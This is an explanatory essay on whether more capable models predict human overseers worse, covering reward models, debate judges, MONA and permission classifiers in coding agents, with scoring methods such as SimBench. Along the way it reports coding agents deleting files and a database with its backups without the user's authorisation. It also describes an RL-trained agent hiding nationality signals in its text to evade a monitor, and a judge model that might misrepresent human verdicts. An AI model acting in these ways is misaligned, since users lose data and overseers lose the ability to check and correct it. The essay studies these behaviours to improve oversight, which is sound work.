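# Will more capable models become worse at predicting their human overseers?

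## The question and the terms it needs

A human overseer is a person whose choices or judgments train, correct or permit what an AI system does. An AI system can propose more actions in an hour than one person can read with care, so developers use models in place of some human judgments. In many of these arrangements, a model predicts what an overseer would choose or approve, and the system acts on the prediction. Reward models, which score outputs as human judges would, are one example. All such arrangements need the prediction to be right, and developers replace their models with more capable ones every few months. The replacement may not predict people better, even though it does most other things better.

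Suppose a developer tells an AI agent, a model that can run commands on her computer, to free up disk space before the night's backup. The agent proposes to delete 3,000 files in a folder named old_results, which nobody has opened for eight months. The developer has already answered some sixty requests for permission that day. Instead of asking her again, the software passes the record of the session to a second model, which must predict whether she would allow the deletion. If it wrongly predicts yes, the agent deletes files she would have kept, and if it wrongly predicts no, the disk stays full and the backup may fail. Predicted approval is the second model's estimate of whether, or how strongly, she would approve. Predictive fidelity, or fidelity for short, is how closely the model's predicted choices match the choices people actually make.

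The developer is invented, but accidents of this kind happen. Fadilpašić's *'I broke something'* (2026) reports that an agent in Claude Code, a coding tool from the AI company Anthropic, deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. Euronews' *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (2026) relays an account from the platform X of an agent that deleted a database and then all the backups during a routine task, without asking anyone to confirm.

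The second model has a real counterpart too. Claude Code used to ask its users by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says this led to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The company's remedy, auto mode, uses a classifier, a model that allows or blocks each proposed action, "acting as a substitute for a human approver". Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* lists mass file deletion first among its examples of what the classifier checks for. In August 2026 the company made auto mode the default on several subscription plans.

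Anthropic's classifier, however, does not try to reproduce the user's click. Anthropic instructs it to decide whether the user authorised an action, which is a stricter test than whether the action serves the user's goal. In one incident from the company's log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", a branch being a separate line of work within a code project. The agent listed the branches on the shared server, picked out a set by matching their names, and issued a command to delete them. That fitted the words of the request, but the user may have meant only the branches on their own machine. Predicting the click would also be a poor goal because users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), so a program that always answered "allow" would match nearly every click and stop nothing. Before anyone can measure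 fidelity, someone has to choose whether the model should predict the developer as she is at six in the evening or as she would be after a night's sleep, and in this case the target is the tired developer at six.

### Why capability could help, and why it could hurt

Language models learn from text written by people, and much of it records people judging, hesitating and making mistakes, such as code reviews, complaints and accounts of deleting the wrong folder. To predict such text well, a model has to capture what its writers notice and what they miss. A stronger model should capture finer details, such as that a folder called old_results worries a developer more than one called tmp, or that a person who refused two deletions an hour ago will probably refuse another. A weak model may fail to identify what a command does, which leaves it little chance of predicting a developer's reaction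 to it.

Now suppose the stronger model has also worked out, from commands earlier in the session, that an exact copy of old_results sits in an archive, so the deletion is harmless. The developer has forgotten the archive, and if the request came up on her screen, she would see the word "results" and refuse. To predict her correctly, the model has to ignore the archive. The model could also make the opposite error. If the folder contained a link into a colleague's data that the model detected but the tired developer missed, the model would predict a refusal when she would click "allow". That mistake would protect the files, but a system that relies on such mistakes is not relying on her judgment.

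Economists know a human version of this problem. *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings* (Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber, 1989) challenged the standard assumption in economics that better-informed people can reproduce the judgments of less-informed people. People with the "curse of knowledge" cannot ignore what they privately know, even when ignoring it would benefit them. The experiments studied people, so they are only an analogy for language models, but they give us a reason to check whether more capable models have the same problem.

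Reasoning creates a related risk. The longer a model reasons about the deletion, the better it judges whether the deletion is safe, but the developer may never consider that question. Making a good choice is a different task from predicting someone else's. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) make this point about games in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player can gain by deviating alone. A model that plays at equilibrium would predict human players poorly, because they systematically depart from it.

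The trade-off isn't inevitable. An experienced teacher knows both the right answer to a sum and the wrong answer that half the class will give. A model could also reason about a developer who has already seen sixty prompts, has a long command to review and is wearing her coat, and predict that she will skim. Much depends on whether the model's training rewards it for distinguishing what is correct from what a person will do, and different kinds of training reward different things.

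### Four meanings of "more capable"

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by over 100 independent experts, describes the stages in which developers build a language model. In pre-training, they train the model on a vast body of text to predict what comes next, which produces a base model. Given the opening of a forum post about a lost folder, a base model writes a plausible continuation in the style of someone who might have posted it.

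Post-training is further training that turns a base model into a post-trained model, such as an assistant or a reasoning model. Part of this training uses human feedback. People judge the model's outputs, and the training makes the kind they prefer more likely. Another part uses tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics or code.

Test-time compute is the computation a model uses at run time to reason before it answers, usually by writing out intermediate steps. Anthropic's classifier, as the company first described it, starts with a yes-or-no verdict made without reasoning. If that verdict is to block, the same model reads the material again and reasons step by step before it decides. Only the final instruction and the amount of computation differ between the two verdicts.

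"More capable" can refer to a change at any of these points, or to a new release that changes several at once.

| What "more capable" means | What changes | What a clean comparison holds fixed |
|---|---|---|
| More pre-training compute | The size of the model, the amount of text it learns from, or both | The design, the kind of text and any later training |
| A newer generation | Possibly everything: text, design, size, post-training | Often only the developer and the approximate size |
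| More post-training | The training after the base model | The base model |
| More reasoning before answering | The computation spent on each answer | The trained model itself |

Some of these changes could raise fidelity while others lower it. More pre-training gives a model more human text to learn from, which is the main reason for optimism about prediction. Post-training gives it a different goal, and extra reasoning changes how it uses what it has learned. A result about one change is therefore weak evidence about the others.

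Two of the comparisons are easy to get wrong. Reasoning models owe their reasoning partly to post-training, so comparing one with an ordinary assistant varies the post-training as well as the test-time compute. Isolating the effect of reasoning requires varying how long a single model reasons. Comparing generations of models is harder still. If a developer's new model predicts overseers worse than the old one, the cause might be its training text, its size or its post-training. Comparing the two base models narrows the possibilities, if the developer has released both.

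Someone deciding whether to upgrade can rarely compare two models that differ in only one way. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, earlier improvements came largely from bigger models and more data, but those since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use. So even if larger base models do predict people better, that finding would not cover the parts of a current upgrade that matter most.

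### How people should choose and how they do

A normative account of choice describes how people should choose by some standard, while a descriptive account describes how they do choose. For example, suppose someone offers you either $45 for certain or a coin flip that pays $100 on heads and nothing on tails. The flip is worth 0.5 × $100 = $50 on average, so you should flip if the standard is to maximise your average winnings. Many people would take the $45. They are risk-averse, which here means they give up $5 on average to avoid the chance of getting nothing.

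Taking the certain $45 is a mistake by the standard of average winnings. But expected utility theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* calls the orthodox normative theory, permits more choices. Under this theory, each person can assign any value, or utility, to each outcome, and needs only to choose the option with the highest utility on average. Suppose the utility of a sum of money is its square root, so that each extra dollar matters a little less than the one before. The certain $45 then has a utility of about 6.7, and the coin flip has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 = 5, so taking the $45 is the correct choice. Calling a prediction "too rational" therefore means little unless we specify the standard of rationality.

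Some patterns of risk aversion break even the lenient standard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* (2017) works through the best-known case, which the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. It takes two choices:

- $1 million for certain, or a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing.
- An 11% chance of $1 million, or a 10% chance of $5 million, with nothing otherwise in either case.

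Allais held that a substantial share of people would take the certain million in the first choice and the chance of $5 million in the second. If u(1) and u(5) are the utilities of $1 million and $5 million, and the utility of nothing is zero, then preferring the certain million means that u(1) > 0.10 u(5) + 0.89 u(1), which simplifies to 0.11 u(1) > 0.10 u(5). Preferring the chance of $5 million means that 0.10 u(5) > 0.11 u(1), so no utilities satisfy both preferences. According to the encyclopedia, expected utility still has wide support as a norm, but theorists no longer generally regard it as an adequate description of what people do.

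If a model assumes that people strictly maximize expected utility, then for every person with Allais's pattern it will predict one of the two choices correctly and the other incorrectly, whatever utilities it assigns. Understanding the theory better does not fix this. The model has to represent the extra weight these people give to certainty, even if they would disown that preference once someone showed them the algebra.

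Deleting the files is a gamble of the same general kind. Keeping them has a certain outcome, while deleting them brings a modest gain and a small chance of a painful loss. One overseer refuses even when the odds clearly favor deletion, and another clicks "allow" without weighing anything.

Post-training could make a model worse at predicting either of them. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) suggest that base models may pick up human shortcuts and biases from text, which training for normatively correct answers may then overwrite. Shapira and colleagues attribute the problem to human approval. Evaluators reward responses that are fair, cooperative and socially appropriate, so a model may learn "to predict behavior that people endorse rather than behavior they exhibit". If the developer is asked in the morning whether a careful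 engineer would approve the deletion of a folder without reading it, she will say no. Her answer reflects what she endorses, but it poorly predicts what she does at six.

### Falling, flat, or rising more slowly

People who worry about how well more capable models will predict their overseers may be making any of three claims. Suppose an old model and its successor each predict the developer's answers to the same 1,000 requests. The old model gets 900 right, and the successor completes twice as many programming tasks as the old model.

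If the successor gets 870 right, fidelity has fallen. If it gets 900 right, fidelity has stayed flat while other abilities rose. If it gets 920 right, fidelity has risen, but more slowly than programming ability. Only the first case counts as becoming worse at predicting overseers. Researchers use the term "inverse scaling" for results that get worse as models get larger or train on more data.

The other two outcomes can still cause trouble. Suppose the old agent proposed 1,000 actions a day, and the old model mispredicted the developer on 100 of them. If a new agent proposes 3,000 a day and a new model mispredicts the developer on 8% of them, there are 240 mispredictions a day. The number of errors rises even though fidelity has improved, and a more able agent's actions may also do more damage when they go wrong. But this depends on upgrading the agent. Replacing only the predicting model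 would reduce the errors from 100 a day to 80.

Similarly, a widening gap between two models doesn't necessarily mean that either is getting worse. Suppose that from one generation to the next, a developer's base models go from 70% to 80% correct, and its post-trained models go from 68% to 72%. Post-training now reduces fidelity by 8 points instead of 2, but the post-trained models have still improved. The larger gap is a reason to look for better post-training or to use the base model as the predictor, but not to keep the older post-trained model.

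Scores can stay flat because a model is already near the highest score it can reach, which usually doesn't explain falling scores. If two qualified overseers who see the same request agree only 90% of the time, a model that matches one of them 90% of the time may have little left to learn from the request itself. The claim that fidelity rises more slowly than other abilities is hard to test, because a point of accuracy about the developer and a point on a programming test have no common unit. It becomes testable once the comparison has a stated purpose, such as finding out whether wrongly permitted deletions per week rise or fall when a particular agent and a particular predictor change together.

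## Finding where an oversight scheme depends on predicting the overseer

An oversight scheme depends on prediction wherever a model's output settles a question that a person would otherwise decide. You can find these points by following one action from when the agent proposes it to when it takes effect. At each decision, it helps to record what the model estimates, whose judgment the estimate replaces, and when a real person next checks. A scheme's name is a poor guide to where it depends on prediction, because training "from human feedback" can run for long stretches with no human watching, and some schemes in which two AI systems argue with each other also need a model of the person who judges them.

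### Which of her judgments?

The developer with the full disk could give at least three answers to a request to delete the folder old_results. Her immediate reaction, at six in the evening, is to click "allow" without reading the folder's name. Her judgment after an hour's reflection is to refuse, because she realizes that nobody has checked what the folder contains. If a colleague then reminds her of the archived copy, her judgment with full information is to allow the deletion.

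Her click matches her fully informed judgment here only by luck. If there were no archive copy, she would still click "allow" at six, but with full information she would refuse. Because most requests are harmless, a long record of clicks can look like good evidence about her informed judgment until a dangerous request arrives.

The three targets also differ in how much effort they take to collect. Software logs immediate reactions automatically, while reflection takes an hour per answer. Fully informed judgments usually can't be collected, because someone would first have to know all the relevant facts. The nearest substitutes are asking an expert to review the answer or waiting to see what happens.

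It also matters which model predicts the overseer. Some schemes use a separate model only to estimate the overseer's judgment, so a developer can test it alone and keep it unchanged while upgrading the agent. In other schemes, the agent itself both predicts what its overseer would approve and chooses what to do. Upgrading that agent changes both abilities at once, and its estimate of the overseer's approval may never appear as a number that anyone could score.

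### Reward models

A reward model predicts human judgments and is separate from the agent being trained. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used one to train agents in Atari games and simulated robotics without giving them the true score. Three processes ran at the same time. The agent acted and adjusted its behavior to earn more predicted reward. The software picked pairs of one- to two-second video clips of that behavior, and a person judged which clip in each pair was better. The reward model adjusted its scores to fit the judgments so far.

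The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model. If the reward model gives outputs A and B the scores r(A) and r(B), the predicted probability that a person prefers B is

P(B over A) = exp(r(B)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(B) − r(A)))).

Suppose the developer asks an assistant whether she can delete old_results. Answer A is "Yes, nobody has opened it for eight months", and answer B is "Probably, but check first whether another project links to it". If the reward model scores A at 1.2 and B at 2.0, the difference is 0.8, and the predicted probability that a judge picks B is 1 / (1 + exp(−0.8)), or about 69%. The penalty is −ln 0.69, about 0.37, if the judge picks B, and −ln 0.31, about 1.17, if the judge picks A. Training adjusts the scores to minimize the total penalty over all comparisons. This total is the negative log-likelihood, a measure of how badly the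 predicted probabilities fit what people chose.

Adding 100 to both scores would leave every probability unchanged, so a score of 2.0 means nothing on its own. For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, recommends evaluating a reward model on comparisons it was not trained on and on the behavior it produces. The formula comes from the Bradley-Terry model, which, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, gives each item a single hidden strength and treats people's choices as noisy reflections of those strengths. If a judge usually prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can reproduce those preferences, however capable the network that assigns the scores.

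The judges in the 2017 experiments were contractors who had read a task description of one or two sentences. They spent three to five seconds on the average comparison, so the reward model learned to predict the immediate reactions of hired non-experts. Christiano and colleagues allowed for slips by assuming a 10% chance that the judge answered at random, which caps the predicted probability of any choice at 95%. The formula doesn't require quick answers, and if the judges had spent an hour on each pair, the same procedure would have fitted their judgment after reflection. A reward model's target depends on how the developer collects the comparisons, so the judges' instructions and time per item are better evidence of that target than the network's design.

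Real people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. The software trained several reward models on different samples of the comparisons and showed people the pairs of clips on which the models disagreed most, although in some tasks this made results worse. If the person marked two clips as impossible to compare, the software dropped the pair, so the reward model learned nothing from it. New comparisons during training stopped the agent from exploiting weaknesses in the reward model. The scheme itself doesn't provide for any human judgments after training ends.

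### Approval-directed agents

Paul Christiano, that experiment's lead author, had earlier proposed having the agent itself make the prediction. Arbital's *Approval directed agents* describes the proposal using an overseer named Hugh and an agent named Arthur. Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give each possible action "if he considered it at length", then takes the action with the highest expected rating.

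Hugh's ratings are usually hypothetical, so one Hugh can oversee many agents, and he can "think" about each small decision for longer than anyone could in practice. Christiano imagines a question-answering system that can assign a probability to any sentence. For each available action, the agent would use this system to predict how Hugh would rate the action from 0 to 1 if he understood the situation and had a few hours to consider it.

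This is a judgment after reflection, and the phrase "understood the situation" already includes part of the third target. Christiano also lets the hypothetical Hugh use powerful computers, assistants and hindsight. He is warier of giving Hugh much more time, because very long reflection might change Hugh's priorities unexpectedly. A few hours at a desk are closer to ordinary life, so their results are easier to predict.

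Giving the imagined overseer more information than the agent has can backfire. In Christiano's example, Arthur, the agent, thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and believes that Hugh, the overseer, knows whether it will. If Hugh rates the best action 1 and everything else 0, the expected rating is 0.99 for crossing and 0.01 for a detour, so Arthur drives across. Arthur predicts Hugh's ratings well, but the rating rule leads him to take the risk because it treats a slightly slow route and a fall into the river as equally bad.

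One of Christiano's two remedies is to make the ratings reflect how good or bad each outcome is. If a safe crossing is rated 1, a detour 0.995 and a collapse 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99, which is lower than the detour's. The other remedy is for Hugh to judge the action by what Arthur knew beforehand, giving a high rating only if Arthur knew that the bridge was safe. Anyone who asks a model to predict a fully informed overseer has to decide how that overseer should rate actions with uncertain outcomes, as well as address the accuracy of the prediction.

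The basic procedure doesn't specify how often Arthur must ask the real Hugh. Christiano recommends that in high-stakes settings Hugh should sometimes make Arthur consult him even when Arthur already knows the answer, so that Arthur will also ask when he is wrongly confident. These consultations would also be the natural way to test how accurately Arthur predicts Hugh. Hugh would need the same few hours he is given in the hypothetical question, because a quick reply would test a different prediction.

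### MONA

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns to take steps that lead to high reward later. Suppose the disk-cleaning agent first writes a list of unused folders and then deletes what is on the list. If the freed space earns reward, training also reinforces whatever the agent did to the list that made the freed space possible, including describing live folders as unused. MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, removes that incentive. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, train the agent to choose, in situation s, the action a that maximizes

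r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a),

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the overseer's approval, her estimate of how much the step improves the prospects for the rest of the task. Later rewards don't flow back to earlier steps. The agent gains from writing the list only if the list looks useful to her when she reads it.

In MONA, the overseer forecasts how useful a step will be, which is a claim about the world. If the developer replaces her with a model to save her time, the model forecasts what she would say, and predictive fidelity concerns only this second forecast. MONA doesn't need the second forecast, since a human could approve each step in person. But Farquhar and colleagues also allow approval from a model similar to a reward model, or from an AI rater, and they used a Gemini 1.5 Flash model as the rater in their language-model experiments. Those experiments test whether the training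 method works, not whether the rater agrees with people.

One experiment shows why the overseer must not see how things turned out. An agent rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then decided each case from the rewritten text. The researchers had built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while a monitor penalized any mention of it. Under ordinary training, the agent learned to signal nationality in the rewritten text through subtle wording changes, such as a more negative description of the same finances. It didn't learn to do this under MONA. The hidden signalling returned when the researchers replaced the rater's approval with an outcome-based score, which rewarded the rewritten text according to the loan decision a frozen model made from it.

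So MONA needs a judgment made before the outcome. The overseer may reflect for as long as she likes, and the developer may even commission research to help her, but she can't use hindsight, whereas Christiano's hypothetical Hugh could use it freely. A predictor built for one of these schemes may therefore be wrong for the other, even if its output is called "approval" in both.

A stronger predictor can also cause trouble by predicting the wrong thing. Farquhar and colleagues consider an overseer who bases her approval on a prediction market, where traders bet on how well the agent will do. In the loan task, traders might notice the hidden nationality signal, predict a high reward and bid up the price. The traders would be right about the outcome, but the overseer would approve the summary without knowing why it would succeed, and the agent would learn the trick.

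### Debate with a trained judge

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training two agents in a zero-sum debate before a human judge. Both agents receive a question, state their answers and take turns making short statements, and then the judge picks the winner. The hope is that lies are harder to defend than to refute, which would make honest argument the winning strategy.

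In the paper's example, Alice and Bob debate where the judge should go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so a judge who stopped there would pick Bob. Alice then points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge's verdict can flip with each statement, and the scheme uses the final one. In terms of the three targets, that verdict is a judgment after reflection, made with as much of the relevant information as the debaters bring to light.

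Training takes far more debates than people have time to judge, so Irving and colleagues suggest that a separate reward model, trained to predict human verdicts, judge most of them. They expect judging to be easier than debating, so a weaker model could do it, and they propose to measure how closely the model matches human judgment by showing the same debate to the model and to a person. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes market-making, a later variant of debate that requires such a model. In market-making, a single debater repeatedly looks for the argument that will most change the belief of the judge, which is a learned predictor of a human's judgment.

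The debaters predict the human as well. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) proved that, under certain assumptions, a fixed number of human judgments is enough to check even a very long argument. During training, a debater uses its own knowledge to predict how a person would answer a sub-question when it needs to know, while the verifier puts its few questions to a real rater. Once the system is in use, nobody consults a human, and the developer trusts one debater's output unless the other points out a flaw. A debate can thus contain both kinds of predictor, and a newer debating model may change how well the debaters predict people even if the judge stays the same.

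*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, sets out a full argument for safety in which a trained judge model simulates human judgment, which could be an average over several people. The argument needs bounds on how far human judgment systematically departs from the truth and how far the simulation systematically departs from human judgment. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues expect random errors to average out over training. Their main worry about the simulation is that the judge model might deliberately misrepresent what people would say, and they suggest showing that it lacks the skills for such deception. That evidence would not rule out an honest mistake, such as a judge model expecting people to follow a long argument to its end when they actually stop following it partway through.

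Using an ordinary weaker model as the judge is a different substitution. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debate raised the accuracy of human judges from 41.3% to 57.6%, but it did not produce the same correction in weaker AI judges. The accuracy of groups of human judges with weighted votes rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, while no way of combining AI judges improved their accuracy significantly. The AI judges were asked to decide which side was right, not to predict a human verdict, so the result is weak evidence about what a trained predictor could do. But it does mean that a developer can't assume an AI judge will respond to a debate as a person would.

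### Permission classifiers in coding agents

By 2026, millions of small decisions in everyday software work depended on something close to predicted approval. Developers of coding agents first try to settle requests without it. Anthropic, for example, lets its agent read files and edit code inside the project without review, and sends riskier requests to a classifier, such as shell commands, which run directly on the computer. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, runs in a sandbox that limits which files and networks it can reach. In OpenAI's *Auto-review*, when Codex asks to go beyond those limits, a separate agent reviews the request in place of a person. Cursor's *Auto-review Run Mode* describes a similar order for its AI code editor: permitted commands run at once, others run in a sandbox if they can, and a classifier handles the rest.

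All three companies keep the reviewer separate from the agent that does the work. OpenAI explains that the main agent's training pushes it to finish the task, so it may treat an approval boundary as another obstacle. Anthropic also withholds the agent's messages from the classifier, so that the agent can't persuade it to approve an action, and withholds the output of the agent's tools, because an attacker might have planted instructions there. In the disk-space example, the classifier would receive the developer's request and the delete command, but not the listing that showed eight months without use. Cursor's classifier can open files on the user's machine, for instance to read a script before the agent runs it, so neither classifier works from exactly what a user would have on her screen.

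Judging whether a user has authorized an action requires a careful reading of their instructions, and a study by Anthropic shows that this judgment can differ greatly from what the user would click. In the middle of a coding session, the researchers replaced one permission prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Of 1,053 paid testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers refused about 17% of the time early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts. A model that predicted their clicks perfectly would have approved roughly 86% of the dangerous commands.

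Predicting whether a user has authorized an action still means predicting a person's judgment. In an earlier test on 52 real actions that went beyond what users had wanted, Anthropic's classifier let through 17%, or about nine. In most of the misses the company examined, the classifier had identified the danger but misjudged how much the user had consented to. One user had written "Clean up the PR", meaning a proposed set of code changes, and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history. The 52 cases also mix different prediction targets, since some came from employees who refused an action on the spot and others from people who flagged one afterwards, with time to think and perhaps after seeing the damage.

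A model can apply some rules without predicting what its overseer wants. Anthropic instructs its auto mode classifier never to approve sending a user's code or secrets to an outside destination, even if the user seems to want it. A user who wants to send them must leave auto mode or run the command herself.

People get involved mainly after an action is blocked. When Anthropic's classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and tries another approach, and the software brings in the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Cursor prompts the user if its agent still judges a blocked action to be reasonable. Cursor reports that its classifier blocks around 4% of the actions it reviews and that about 7% of chats are interrupted at least once. OpenAI reports that its reviewer approves around 99% of requests and that sessions stop for a human about 200 times less often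 than under manual approval.

This arrangement lets users correct wrongful blocks more easily than wrongful approvals. The software may show a user an action it blocked, but a wrongly approved action runs without a prompt, and she learns of it only if she notices the damage. Cursor's documentation warns that its classifier can "allow a call you would have blocked", but ordinary use doesn't show how often this happens. To measure that, a developer would also have to show people a random sample of the approved actions.

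| Scheme | What the model must predict | Which judgment | How often a human checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | Which of two outputs a judge will prefer | Immediate reaction in the 2017 experiments; reflection if judges take longer | Under 1% of interactions during training in those experiments; no built-in check afterwards |
| Approval-directed agent | The rating its overseer would give each action | Reflection, sometimes with hindsight and extra help | Whenever the overseer requires a consultation; no fixed rate |
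| MONA with a model as approver | The overseer's forecast of a step's usefulness | Reflection, without knowledge of the outcome | As often as the developer collects human approvals in training |
| Debate with a trained judge | The verdict a person would give after the debate | Reflection, with the facts the debaters reveal | On a sample of debates in training; none in use in the 2023 version |
| Permission classifier | Whether the user authorized an action | A considered reading of her instructions | Mostly after blocks; approved actions get no routine check |

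## Choosing what the model must predict and how to score it

A test of fidelity should require the same kind of prediction as the oversight scheme, whether that is a group's distribution of answers, one person's next choice or a preference between two outputs. Good performance on one of these tasks is weak evidence about performance on the others.

### A group, a person or a pair

Suppose 100 overseers see the request to delete old_results, and 70 approve it, 20 refuse and 10 escalate it to someone more senior. The same 20 people might refuse every deletion, so a model that is told who is on duty could predict nearly every refusal. Or all 100 might be equally undecided and answer differently on another day, and then no model could predict individual answers more than 70% of the time. The group's distribution of answers is the same in both cases, so a model that predicts it well may still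 predict the developer's own answer poorly.

Tests on groups also need many people. If the true approval rate is 70% and only 10 overseers answer, the standard error of the observed rate is about 14 percentage points, so even a perfect prediction will often look wrong. With 300 overseers, it falls below 3 points. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), a benchmark of simulated survey answers, estimates its human distributions from full survey datasets for this reason.

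To test how well a model predicts one person's next choice, a tester needs only a record of that person's decisions, with some hidden from the model. Pairwise preferences are easier to collect than approvals, because a judge can often say which of two outputs is better without having a fixed standard for either. But preferring an output doesn't imply approving it, since a developer who prefers a plan that deletes 300 live files to one that deletes 3,000 would refuse both.

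### What to ask, and where to read the answer

A tester can ask a model what it would do, tell it to play a person, or ask it to predict what that person would do. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) compared these framings on 101 questions from the World Values Survey. It measured the gap, on a scale from 0 to 1, between a model's answers and the real answers from a country. For GPT-5.4, the gap was 0.341 when the prompt named no country, 0.313 when the model played a person from the country, and 0.270 when it predicted such a person's answer. Prediction also worked best for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 did about equally well with role-play and prediction.

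Since wording alone can change the score this much, anyone comparing an old model with its successor should try several framings on both. A prompt that suits the old model could make the new one look worse than it is. Refusals also make scores harder to compare. Gemini gave a usable answer to only 79% of the prediction questions, against 97% for GPT-5.4, so their averages cover different sets of questions.

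The tester must also decide how to obtain the prediction. One method uses the probabilities a language model assigns to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). If the options are A for approve, B for refuse and C for escalate, software can read the probabilities of those three letters directly. *Survey Response Generation* (2025) warns that many providers return only the few most probable tokens, which may leave a rare answer such as "escalate" without a probability. A second method is to ask the model to write out percentages. A third is to request a single answer many times and count the results, but this can hide most of what the model has learned about how people's answers vary. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026), repeated requests for one travel destination produced very few different answers, while a single request for a whole distribution covered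 about 35 destinations.

For post-trained models, stated percentages usually match a group's answers better than token probabilities do. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *Speak vs. Know*, tested three such models on the World Values Survey. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, token probabilities scored between 0.77 and 0.80 and stated percentages between 0.84 and 0.88. Stated percentages scored higher mainly because they better matched the spread of answers, while token probabilities were concentrated on one or two options where real people were divided. The two methods were about equally good at identifying the most common answer.

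However, the two methods disagreed about the most common answer on 37% of the questions. When software takes a model's most probable answer, as with a permission classifier that only outputs "allow" or "block", the token probabilities determine the output. Testing the classifier's stated percentages could therefore give it credit for knowledge that has no effect on its verdicts. It is safest to extract the prediction in the test exactly as the deployed system does.

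### Accuracy and correlation

Accuracy is the share of choices a model predicts correctly. It is easy to understand, but it can be high for uninteresting reasons. For example, the program that always answers "allow" matches 97% of clicks.

Correlation measures whether predictions and real answers rise and fall together. For predictions x and real answers y, with averages x̄ and ȳ, it is

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²).

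Correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relationship. The program that always answers "allow" can't get a high correlation, because its predictions never vary, which makes the formula divide by zero. But correlation doesn't measure whether the overall level of the predictions is right. If overseers approve three kinds of request 70%, 80% and 90% of the time, and a model predicts 10%, 20% and 30%, the correlation is 1, although every prediction is 60 percentage points too low.

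Accuracy and correlation can give very different impressions of the same predictions. Toubia (2025) reports 19 preregistered studies of "digital twins", language models that receive detailed data about one person and predict that person's answers. The twins were right 75% of the time, but their correlation with the real answers was only about 0.2. Personas built from demographic facts alone were just as accurate. Scimex's *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors'*, a news summary of the version published later, puts the twins slightly ahead. By either account, most of the 75% came from knowing how people in general answer. A developer testing a predictor of her own choices should therefore also run the test with her personal record removed from the prompt.

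### Scoring a whole distribution

Negative log-likelihood, the penalty that training minimizes in a reward model, also works as a test score. If a model gives probability q to the choice a person makes, the penalty is −ln q. Averaged over a group whose answers have the distribution P, for a model that predicts Q, it is

−Σ P ln Q,

where the sum runs over the options. The lowest possible value occurs when Q equals P, and it is above zero whenever people disagree. The penalty grows without limit as a model becomes confidently wrong. A refusal that the model thought 20% likely costs 1.6, and one that it thought 0.1% likely costs 6.9.

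*SIMBENCH* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of how well models predict groups of people, uses a bounded score instead. The model has to predict what share of a group chose each answer to a multiple-choice question. The questions come from 20 datasets with participants from more than 130 countries, and include moral dilemmas, risky choices, personality tests and opinion surveys. One part of the benchmark has 7,167 test cases about broad populations, such as American workers on an online task platform. Another has 6,343 cases about narrower groups, such as people aged 30 to 49, from the five surveys with enough participants.

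The SimBench score is

S = 100 (1 − Σ|P − Q| / Σ|P − U|),

where U is the uniform distribution, which gives every option the same probability. A perfect prediction scores 100, a uniform guess scores 0, and anything further from the truth than a uniform guess is negative. This formula fails when people's answers are themselves uniform, because the denominator is then zero. For its published results, SimBench therefore divides by the average distance from uniform across the question's whole dataset. The best of the 45 models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from early 2025, scored 40.8, and ten models scored below zero.

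SimBench's comparisons by model size, post-training and reasoning all use this score, and two features of the design affect how far they apply to overseers. First, no test case involves predicting a particular person. Second, SimBench uses token probabilities for base models and stated percentages for post-trained ones, because every post-trained model that Hu and colleagues checked did worse on token probabilities. Each kind of model gets the method that works better for it, but any difference between the two kinds may then come from the method as well as the training.

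The example of the 100 overseers shows how much the choice of score matters. Of these overseers, 70% approved, 20% refused and 10% escalated. Model A predicts 90%, 5% and 5%, and model B predicts 50%, 30% and 20%. Model A's absolute errors are 0.20, 0.15 and 0.05, and model B's are 0.20, 0.10 and 0.10, so both sum to 0.40. The uniform guess has errors that sum to 0.733, so both models score 100 × (1 − 0.40/0.733) = 45.5.

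The average log penalty for model A is −(0.7 ln 0.90 + 0.2 ln 0.05 + 0.1 ln 0.05) = 0.97. For model B it is −(0.7 ln 0.50 + 0.2 ln 0.30 + 0.1 ln 0.20) = 0.89. Predicting the true shares gives the minimum possible penalty, 0.80.

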